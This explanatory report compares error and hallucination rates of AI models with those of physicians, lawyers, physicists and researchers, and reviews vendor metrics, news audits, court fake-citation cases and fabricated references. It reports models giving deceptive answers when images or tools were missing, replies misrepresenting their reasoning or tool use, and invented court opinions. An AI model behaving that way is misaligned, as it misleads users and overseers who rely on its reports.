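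The reviewers also rated how much harm each error could do, from 0 to 7. The average was 1.35 for the model's errors and 1.34 for the physicians'. Because the model made more errors, its summaries had a higher overall harm score, 0.84 against 0.36, though both are low. Errors that could cause permanent harm or worse were rare. In the journal version (2025), the model made six, five of them omissions, and the physicians made five.

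Vectara's hallucination rate counts only unsupported statements, so it would miss most of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and the physicians. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use faithfulness tests to approve medical software.

A larger and more recent study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), compared 292 pairs of summaries from one week in April 2025 at a Dutch university hospital. Each pair had one summary written by a physician and one by GPT-4o, running inside the hospital's record system. Two clinicians rated each pair without knowing the source of either summary. They gave both versions similar scores for correctness but scored the physicians' versions higher for completeness. The model's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204, which probably explains much of the difference. Of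 the 20 model summaries rated least complete, half lacked the course of the illness and nine lacked the plan for managing it.

Both clinicians judged 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the model's trustworthy enough for routine use. Both rejected nine of the model's and none of the physicians'.

Mehri and colleagues report that the raters found no hallucinations, but this is weak evidence that there were none. The raters didn't have the patients' full records, so they couldn't detect a false statement if it was plausible. Williams and colleagues gave their reviewers the notes, and the reviewers found hallucinations from both models and human experts.

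Physicians also did better in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), a study of the notes that emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to another team. The physicians' notes got the top mark for correctness in 91% of ratings, compared with 65% for the model's notes.

Doctors who use such tools complain about omissions too. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive, and the physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. But one hallucination could have led a doctor to treat a patient wrongly, because the summary described the narrowing of the patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

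### HealthBench Professional

Models outscore physicians on HealthBench Professional, a test that OpenAI published in April 2026. Its 525 tasks come from conversations between physicians and chatbots and cover consultations, paperwork and medical research. Physicians wrote the criteria used to score each answer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026) reports that physicians scored 43.7 on these tasks, even with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. The highest score, 59.0, went to GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product OpenAI was launching at the time. The product added 10.9 points to GPT-5.4's score, more than twice the 4.4 points by which the model alone beat the physicians.

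The original HealthBench rewarded accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* (2025). If the new test's criteria are similar, its scores measure the quality of answers more than how often they contain something false. A doctor who names the right drug in one line could then score lower than a model that also lists the side effects. The physicians' score of 43.7 doesn't mean that 56% of what they wrote was false.

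The choice of tasks probably worked against the models. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical AI system, reports that OpenAI selected the 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. About a third of the selected tasks come from sessions in which physicians deliberately looked for the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they would in a random sample, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026). But OpenAI designed the test and sells the product that outperformed the physicians, so hospitals should want someone without a stake in the result to repeat it.

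### Legal work

Vals AI, which tests AI products, has published two studies comparing them with practicing lawyers. The first, the *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025), covered four products and seven tasks, such as summarizing documents, answering questions about them and marking up contracts. Harvey Assistant did best. According to a news account on Xira, it was tested on six tasks, beat the lawyers on four and matched them on a fifth, drawing up chronologies. It scored 94.8% on questions about documents.

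The second, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), tested legal research. Lawyers and four products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) answered 200 US legal questions that large law firms had helped develop. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct in substance and contained nothing incorrect, so accuracy here is close to a response-level measure. It made up half of the overall score. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), another 40% was for citing good authorities and 10% for an answer fit to share with a client.

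All four products, including ChatGPT, which is not a legal product, scored higher than the lawyers. The lawyers still did better on questions that needed more nuance (Scott, 2025, *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*). The products also struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions or called for specific citations (*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, 2025).

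These results are a little flattering to the industry, because companies could choose whether to appear. In the first report, each company picked its own tasks, and LexisNexis withdrew from all but legal research after Vals AI had written up the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part in the second and then kept its results private. vLex declined to enter, saying the test did not suit products for large organizations. If companies with bad results tend to drop out, the remaining average will be too high. The second report is good evidence that four particular products beat a group of lawyers, but weaker evidence about the rest of the market.

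The Vals AI tests of legal research are old. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* (2025) dates them to the first three weeks of July 2025, before the release of GPT-5. The Stanford tests of legal research tools are older still and give no error rate for lawyers.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest problems they could think of that had a definite, unpublished answer. Many adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. For example, one paper had studied a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the new problem was to find a similar result in four. One of that paper's authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days without help from AI.

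Models could search the web, write programs and run them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of about $2.30. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, solved 46. Without web search, both solved 46. The open-weight models did much worse. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with search and 25 without. Each model attempted each problem once, so a gap of two or three problems could be chance.

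No group of physicists took the test, so there is no human score to compare with Astra's 49. But the specialists' own solutions give some idea of how often experts make mistakes. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then checked with the specialists and found subtle errors in their solutions. Once the specialists corrected these errors, those answers all proved right. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many solutions had errors, but even three would be 6% of the set, compared with Astra's error rate of 2%.

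That comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialists. They were writing problems for a test rather than preparing a paper, so they had less reason than usual to check their work. Some had also used AI to help solve the problems, so some of the errors may have been the AI's. Still, the model made fewer mistakes than they did, even though they chose their own problems and often used code they had already written.

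Most of the models' mistakes were errors of reasoning, not invented facts. Without web search, Astra declared two solvable problems impossible. Weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas for the four-dimensional problem. One of Opus's errors was closer to a faithfulness error. Opus found a relevant paper and used its starting values instead of the ones specified in the question. It didn't make this mistake without web access.

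### Open-ended research

Researchers reach a calculation with a definite answer late in a project, after they have chosen a question and made it precise. Chandra and colleagues write that current models are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and that they tend to propose problems physicists find dull. They present these as impressions from their own experience, not measurements.

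These would be serious faults in a researcher, but a model could have either one without saying anything false. It could get every calculation right and still work on a question that nobody needs answered. Chandra and colleagues conclude that, for now, human experts have to set the direction.

### Misquoted sources in published papers

Researchers have checked one another's citations since the 1980s, so the human error rate is unusually well documented. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations in the medical literature. A quotation here is any claim that an author attributes to a source, whether verbatim or paraphrased.

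Of the quotations checked, 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% contained a major error, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. In one major error, authors wrote that patients with a certain memory disorder had an intact short-term memory span and cited sources that never mentioned the disorder. A typical minor error turned "42 abscesses in 40 patients" into "42 patients". The 16.9% also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from elsewhere.

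The rate varied widely between studies but showed no improvement over four decades. The total is about a third lower than the 25.4% that Jergas and Baethge (2015) reported in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, but mostly because the method changed. Many of the underlying studies report only the number of references, and papers cite each reference about 1.6 times on average. If 100 references yield 25 errors, the rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the old studies, they got 17.0%, almost the same as the new total.

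HalluHard provides the most comparable figures for models. In its research questions, 93% of the references Claude Opus 4.5 gave with web search were correct, but about a quarter of the claims attached to those correct references lacked support. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, about half of such claims lacked support. Both rates of unsupported claims are well above the 17% for medical papers.

The true gap may be smaller. Most of the human quotations came from peer-reviewed, edited papers, while HalluHard graded a chatbot's first draft. HalluHard's questions are also deliberately hard, and its judge makes mistakes. A fairer test would have researchers and models write the same literature review and have the same checkers grade both versions. The comparison excludes invented sources, because Baethge and Jergas counted only misrepresentations of a source's content.

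The human error rate is high enough to matter to lawmakers. A medical article with 30 quotations would contain about five errors on average, so most medical researchers would break a rule that required every citation to support its claim.

### Judging one's own answers

A wrong answer does less damage if it comes with a warning that it may be wrong. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how well chatbots and people give such warnings. The human participants were ordinary Americans, not experts, and the tasks included predicting football results, recognizing sketches and answering trivia questions.

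In one experiment from early 2025, 110 people answered 22 trivia questions, and four chatbots each answered the same questions 100 times. Every question asked whether a number was above or below a given value, so guessing would get 11 right on average. Participants estimated their scores before and after answering.

| | Average right answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
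| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

A typical person's prediction of their own score was off by 3.5 questions, about the same as ChatGPT's and worse than Sonnet's, which was off by 2.2. People's average prediction was very close to their average score only because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

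Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. A right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one 65% of the time for Sonnet and 50% of the time, no better than chance, for people. The questions were so hard for people that they couldn't tell which of their guesses were right.

Experience with a task improved people's estimates of their own performance more than it improved most models' estimates. In the sketching game, Gemini predicted that it would recognize ten of 20 drawings, recognized fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized 14. People's estimates became more accurate after they had played. Haiku was the only chatbot whose estimates improved in both trivia experiments.

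Across all five experiments, the models estimated their overall scores more accurately than people estimated theirs in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally well in four and less accurately in seven. This doesn't show that models estimate their own accuracy better than professionals do in their own field. A radiologist may be poor at judging how accurate her football predictions are but very good at recognizing which scans need a second opinion.

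The chatbots in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that newer models are still too confident on average, especially on hard tests, but not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people. A model's stated confidence is therefore least reliable on difficult questions, where professionals would most like to rely on it.

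### Which side does better at which task

| Task | Model and date of test | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, US | GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 | Physicians, mainly because they left out less |
| Discharge summaries, Netherlands | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Equal on correctness, physicians on completeness |
| Answers to physicians' questions | GPT-5.4 and others, April 2026 | Most models, on a score that is not an error rate |
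| Legal research | Four products, July 2025 | The products, except on some complex questions |
| Physics calculations | GPT-6 Astra, autumn 2026 | Probably the model, though no physicists sat the test |
| Choosing research problems in physics | Current models, autumn 2026 | Physicists, in the experience of Chandra and colleagues, who did not measure it |
| Supporting claims with sources | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, models from late 2025 | Medical researchers, though the tests differ |

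The studies' dates explain some of this. Those that count errors in discharge summaries or rate their correctness used models that are now well behind the best, and a 2026 model might leave less out of a summary. But the age of the models can't explain why physicists find current ones poor at choosing research problems.

The kind of task seems to matter more. Models do best on questions with one definite answer, such as the physics problems, and worst on tasks that require deciding what is important enough to include. A law that required medical software to be at least as reliable as a physician would therefore have to count omissions as well as false statements. If it counted only hallucinations in the narrow sense, GPT-4 Turbo would already have passed in 2024, even though its summaries left out twice as much as the physicians' did.

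## Checks on chatbots in everyday use

Most of the tests above use difficult questions, so they can't show how often people get false answers when they ask a chatbot about a recipe, a rash or the news. Developers can sample their users' conversations, but they are grading their own products. Journalists, fact-checkers and consumer groups are more independent, but they have to write their own questions because they can't see those conversations.

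### OpenAI's tests on ordinary conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search switched on. Another language model, which could also search the web, picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results.

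| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

These figures imply that GPT-5 Thinking made about 0.3 false claims per response, compared with about 1.1 for o3, the model it replaced. It made nearly as many correct claims as o3, so the drop in errors didn't come just from making fewer claims.

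The improvement was smaller for most questions, because ChatGPT sent them to the fast version of GPT-5. That version made a major error in about one in nine responses, a little over half the rate of GPT-4o.

GPT-5 Thinking hallucinated more in ordinary conversations than on some benchmarks. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 0.7% to 1.0% of its claims on LongFact and FActScore were hallucinated. On SimpleQA without search, it answered 40% of questions wrongly, compared with 46% for o3. A regulator who followed only SimpleQA would have missed most of the improvement in everyday use.

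To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge claims the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. These claims can't have been a random sample of GPT-5 Thinking's, because the grader rejected only 4.5% of that model's claims, and people would have had to reject at least 20% to disagree so often. The sample probably contained many claims that were hard to judge, which makes the 75% a poor guide to the grader's overall accuracy.

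### One model, two sets of figures

In December 2025, OpenAI again used representative prompts and found GPT-5.2 Thinking to be on par with its predecessors or slightly better. AIgazine, a news site, reported the values in the charts. The table shows them beside the August figures for GPT-5 Thinking.

| Model and system card | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, August card | 4.5% | 4.8% |
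| GPT-5 Thinking, December card | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, December card | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December card | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5's results in the August card can't fairly be compared with GPT-5.2's in the December card, because GPT-5's own results changed sharply between the two. Its false claims fell by three quarters and its bad responses rose by half. The comparison across cards would show GPT-5.2 with over 80% fewer false claims but a fifth more bad responses. OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model, but an update is unlikely to have caused both changes in GPT-5's results. A change in the prompts or in how the grader divides answers into claims is a more likely cause.

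In the December card, GPT-5.2 made about a quarter fewer false claims than GPT-5 and gave a fifth fewer responses with a major error. GPT-5.1, released between them, did worse than both.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) advertised that GPT-5.2 made errors in 30% fewer responses than GPT-5.1. That figure applies to answers written with search and the maximum reasoning effort, where the share with errors fell from 8.8% to 6.1%. Without search, the share fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%.

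Chatbots also fail in ways that a test with working tools would miss. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking did so 9% of the time. When the browsing tool was broken, the rates were 61% and 11%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, however, was at first more likely than earlier models to invent an answer about a missing image, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as a single whole number.

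OpenAI also used software to check large samples of live traffic from before GPT-5.2's release for replies that misrepresented the model's reasoning. The software flagged 1.6% of replies. This category is broader than hallucination because it includes false claims about using a tool as well as invented facts and citations. However, the check misses false beliefs that the model also relied on in its reasoning, because the reply then matches the reasoning.

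### The move to harder conversations

In 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting hallucination rates for ordinary conversations in the cards it published with its main ChatGPT models.

| Model and date | Conversations tested | Published change from an earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Representative | On par or slightly better |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | High-stakes; flagged by users | 26.8% and 22.5% fewer hallucinations, with search |
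| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Heavy in factual claims; flagged by users; high-stakes | 37.3% fewer false claims on flagged conversations, 52.5% fewer on high-stakes ones |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Flagged by users | "Substantially fewer" errors |

High-stakes prompts cover medicine, law and finance. eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives* gives the percentages for GPT-5.3 Instant, along with smaller falls of 19.7% and 9.6% without search. The percentages for GPT-5.5 Instant come from Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*.

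OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that its rates do not reflect how common errors are in production. Even its broadest set of prompts represents only conversations with many factual claims, and its response-level rate counts minor errors. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expects the error rate in production to be much lower than the rate on flagged conversations. It also added a measure of whether the model repeats the particular error that the user reported.

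Testing on hard prompts makes it easier to detect differences between models. If a model makes an error in 1% of 1,000 ordinary responses and its successor in 0.5%, the difference is between ten errors and five, which could easily be chance. If hard prompts raise the rates to 40% and 20%, the difference is between 400 and 200. But rates on hard prompts can't be compared with earlier rates on ordinary ones. A product whose error rate stays at 5% on ordinary conversations would appear to become eight times worse if its developer switched to reporting a 40% rate on hard prompts.

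Percentage reductions avoid this problem but can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 topics, and 50 of those topics are the same for both. If the developer builds a test from the older model's failures, the older model fails on all 100 and the newer one on only 50. Errors seem to have halved, although the models are equally reliable. The bias is smaller if a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next, or if most complaints were about models older than both. OpenAI says only that the flagged conversations came from "prior models".

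The error reductions for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations flagged by users would together amount to about 50% if both tests used the same conversations. They probably used different ones, because users keep flagging new errors, so the combined figure is a rough guess. It also doesn't measure the share of ordinary answers that are wrong.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. To make this estimate, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. The card's safety tests don't cover factual errors, but OpenAI could apply its fact-checking grader to the same replies and publish the error rate as well.

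### The 4.2% figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This benchmark probably measures something different from the 4.8% figure for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the accompanying text describes a test of false claims that a model makes about its own capabilities. Astra made about a third as many of these false claims as Sol, which matches the two percentages.

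Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, also used archived copies of the page to show that OpenAI changed Astra's figure from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and had changed it back by the next evening. Sol's figure went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points". Noise of that size matters little for a score of 60%, but it is as large as Astra's entire score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

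### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google mainly report results on test questions, so their figures can't be compared with OpenAI's rates for ordinary conversations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and for "input hallucinations", which concern material the user supplied. Anthropic also tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to change a correct answer. Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

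Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gain evidently reflects broader knowledge, and the newer model may still guess as often as the older one.

### What journalists found in answers about the news

In December 2024, 45 BBC journalists judged the answers of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news. They rated each answer on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution, impartiality and context. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 51% of the answers had significant problems.

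The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study of the same four chatbots in 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked questions in 14 languages and checked more than 3,000 answers. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a problem in 31%, factual accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. These shares add up to more than 45% because many answers had more than one problem.

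The 20% figure is the closest of these to a response-level hallucination rate. Some of the sourcing problems would also count as hallucinations, such as a link to a page that does not support the claim, but an answer with no link would not. Broadcasters have an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for audiences.

The 51% and 45% figures are not directly comparable because the second study added many countries, languages and judges. The BBC compared its own results from the two rounds and found some improvement, but errors remained common.

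The EBU figure conflicts less with OpenAI's than it seems to. The journalists collected the chatbots' answers in May and June 2025, before GPT-5 was released, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI's test found a major factual error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses, almost the same as the 20% in which the journalists found accuracy problems. The match is partly coincidence, because the EBU figure averages four products and covers only news. Still, the comparison does not suggest that OpenAI's grader was much more lenient than the journalists.

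### Questions about rights, rules and money

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has started asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* lists the criteria as factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. The first round, in 2026, used 22 questions over ten weeks, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand.

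Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave an outdated policy or figure as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied throughout the UK. In a few cases, a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

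Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 1,500 answers per chatbot, all to the same 22 questions. The design is therefore much better for tracking whether answers change from day to day than for estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general.

Full Fact's choice of task also made a large difference to the results. In an earlier trial in 2026, it asked chatbots to assess false claims and found dozens of major errors. Before that, it had found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as showing Tel Aviv. Identifying a video that appeared an hour ago is much harder than explaining the rules on voter ID, which the government publishes.

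The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, tested models on questions about public services and compared their answers with information on the government's website. Every model's answers varied greatly in quality, with a "long tail" of bad ones. Giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate. An average score would not show these bad answers to someone who asks one question about capital gains tax and acts on the reply.

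People who have never opened a chatbot also get AI answers through Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results. Google says the feature has 2.5 billion monthly users. If one in 1,000 of them saw a serious error in a given month, that would be 2.5 million people.

In late 2025, the British consumer organization Which? included AI Overviews in a test of advice on subjects such as money and travel. TechRound reports scores of 70% for AI Overviews, 69% for Google's Gemini chatbot, 68% for Copilot, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI. Which?'s *Can you trust AI* ranks Perplexity first and ChatGPT second to last, although almost half of the AI users in its survey used ChatGPT. The scores rate the quality of advice, so 70% does not mean that 30% of the answers were false. They suggest that AI Overviews was about as good as Gemini.

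One question in the Which? test deliberately misstated the annual limit for ISAs, a type of tax-free savings account, as £25,000 when it was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave advice without correcting the figure, and a user who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules. Which? also found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, although British visitors don't need it. The correct rules in both cases were easy to find online, so access to search doesn't guarantee that a product will check the user's assumptions.

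### Why news audits can get worse while memory tests improve

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has repeatedly tested whether chatbots spread false claims. In each round, it puts ten false claims circulating online to ten leading chatbots. It words each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it.

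| Share of replies | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rebutted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The share of false replies almost doubled in a year when many models improved on closed-book tests. But the share of correct rebuttals also rose, because the chatbots stopped declining to answer. If they had answered the 31% of prompts they declined in 2024 as accurately as the rest, 26% of all replies that year would have been false. By this estimate, the drop in refusals accounts for about half of the 17-point rise in false replies. It could account for more, since the chatbots probably declined the harder prompts.

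Other evidence shows that chatbots used to decline more often. For *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, the Reuters Institute put 100 questions about the 2024 British election to three chatbots, and Gemini often refused to answer. Developers have since treated needless refusals as a fault. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI promised users fewer "unnecessary dead ends". Fewer refusals make a product more useful, but they also remove a safeguard on questions the chatbot would get wrong.

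NewsGuard blames much of the rise on live search. Search usually helps with settled facts, but when a false story is a few hours old, the only pages about it may come from the people spreading it, including propaganda sites that imitate news outlets. Through search, a chatbot can then pick up and repeat a falsehood too recent to be in its training data.

Chatbots' choice of sources is a particular problem outside English. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that tested six chatbots on current stories from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi. Nine of the ten websites they cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first. Even a model that summarizes such sources perfectly will miss details that only the local press has reported.

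NewsGuard's design also explains some of the change. Each round uses only ten claims, all new, so two or three unusually convincing ones could move the result by several points. Most of the prompts are leading or hostile, so the 35% figure does not measure how often an ordinary news reader would get a false answer.

Broad definitions can also hide progress. If the chatbots in the EBU study had made half as many factual errors but cited sources just as badly, at least 31% of their answers would still have had a significant problem. A closed-book test would have shown the same change as a large improvement, because it checks only whether the facts are right.

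## Errors that get past users

A false statement from a chatbot usually does harm only if nobody catches it. For example, a lawyer may lose a client by filing a brief that cites an invented case, but loses only a few minutes if they look the case up first. The tests above mostly count errors in model output before anyone checks it. Records of errors that reached courts and publishers, and experiments in which people received wrong answers, help to show how many errors people miss.

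### Invented cases in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*) and fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly for defending the cases after the problem came to light.

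Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of similar decisions, in April 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material, as well as some in which AI use was only alleged. Most entries concern invented citations. The table shows how the total has grown, using counts from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the web note *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), the legal data company Vaquill, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

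| Date | Cases worldwide |
|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

A news report's figures for US cases, 1,598 by June 2026 and about 200 a year earlier, must be worldwide totals. The database still had only 1,492 US cases in October 2026, and *AI Hallucination Cases*, a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), put the database's worldwide total at 212 in July 2025.

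People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases. By Vaquill's count, cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases involving lawyers.

The database provides little evidence about which products are to blame, because only 117 of the 587 entries list a tool. About half of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT also has far more users than most of its rivals, so it would probably appear most often even if it made fewer errors than they do.

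### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people wrote with AI, so nobody can calculate how often AI puts invented citations into them. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how hard it is to prove that AI wrote a filing. Surveys show only that use is growing. In one that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of filings written with AI could have grown much faster than the share of associates using it, since someone who tried AI once in 2025 might use it every day in 2026.

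Detection has also changed since *Mata*. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake cases, and some have software that checks citations. Charlotin also finds cases through referrals and automated searches, and says his coverage is best in the United States because court information is easier to get there. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. Because coverage differs by country, the 15-fold gap between the American and British counts does not show that American lawyers are 15 times as careless.

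The invented figures below show how recorded cases can rise fivefold while AI becomes more reliable.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share of these that a court notices and the database records | 5% | 12.5% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 500 |

If the rate of invented citations per filing halved but use of language models quadrupled, the number of filings with an invented citation would double. Courts would then be worse off even if detection improved two and a half times.

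A fall in recorded cases is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but part of the decline comes from delays in finding cases. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23 but then held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters. As more old decisions turn up, the third quarter's count could easily reach the second's. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, less than half the first quarter's total, so a real decline is likely unless late additions more than double that number.

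Such a decline could also occur because more lawyers check citations before filing, even if models invent as many citations as before. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker. He also doubts that the problem was ever very large, telling Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

### Invented references in scientific papers

Scientific papers are easier to study than court filings because researchers can download millions of them and check every reference. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers that cited at least one nonexistent work:

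- 2023: one in 2,828
- 2025: one in 458
- First seven weeks of 2026: one in 277

The audit compared each reference with the record for its claimed identifier, then searched for the mismatches in four databases. A reference that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* gives the system's precision as 91%, so about 9% of the references flagged as fabricated were not. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references went undetected, and they excluded any reference without a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology. They also could not establish the cause, but the possibilities they mention include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research.

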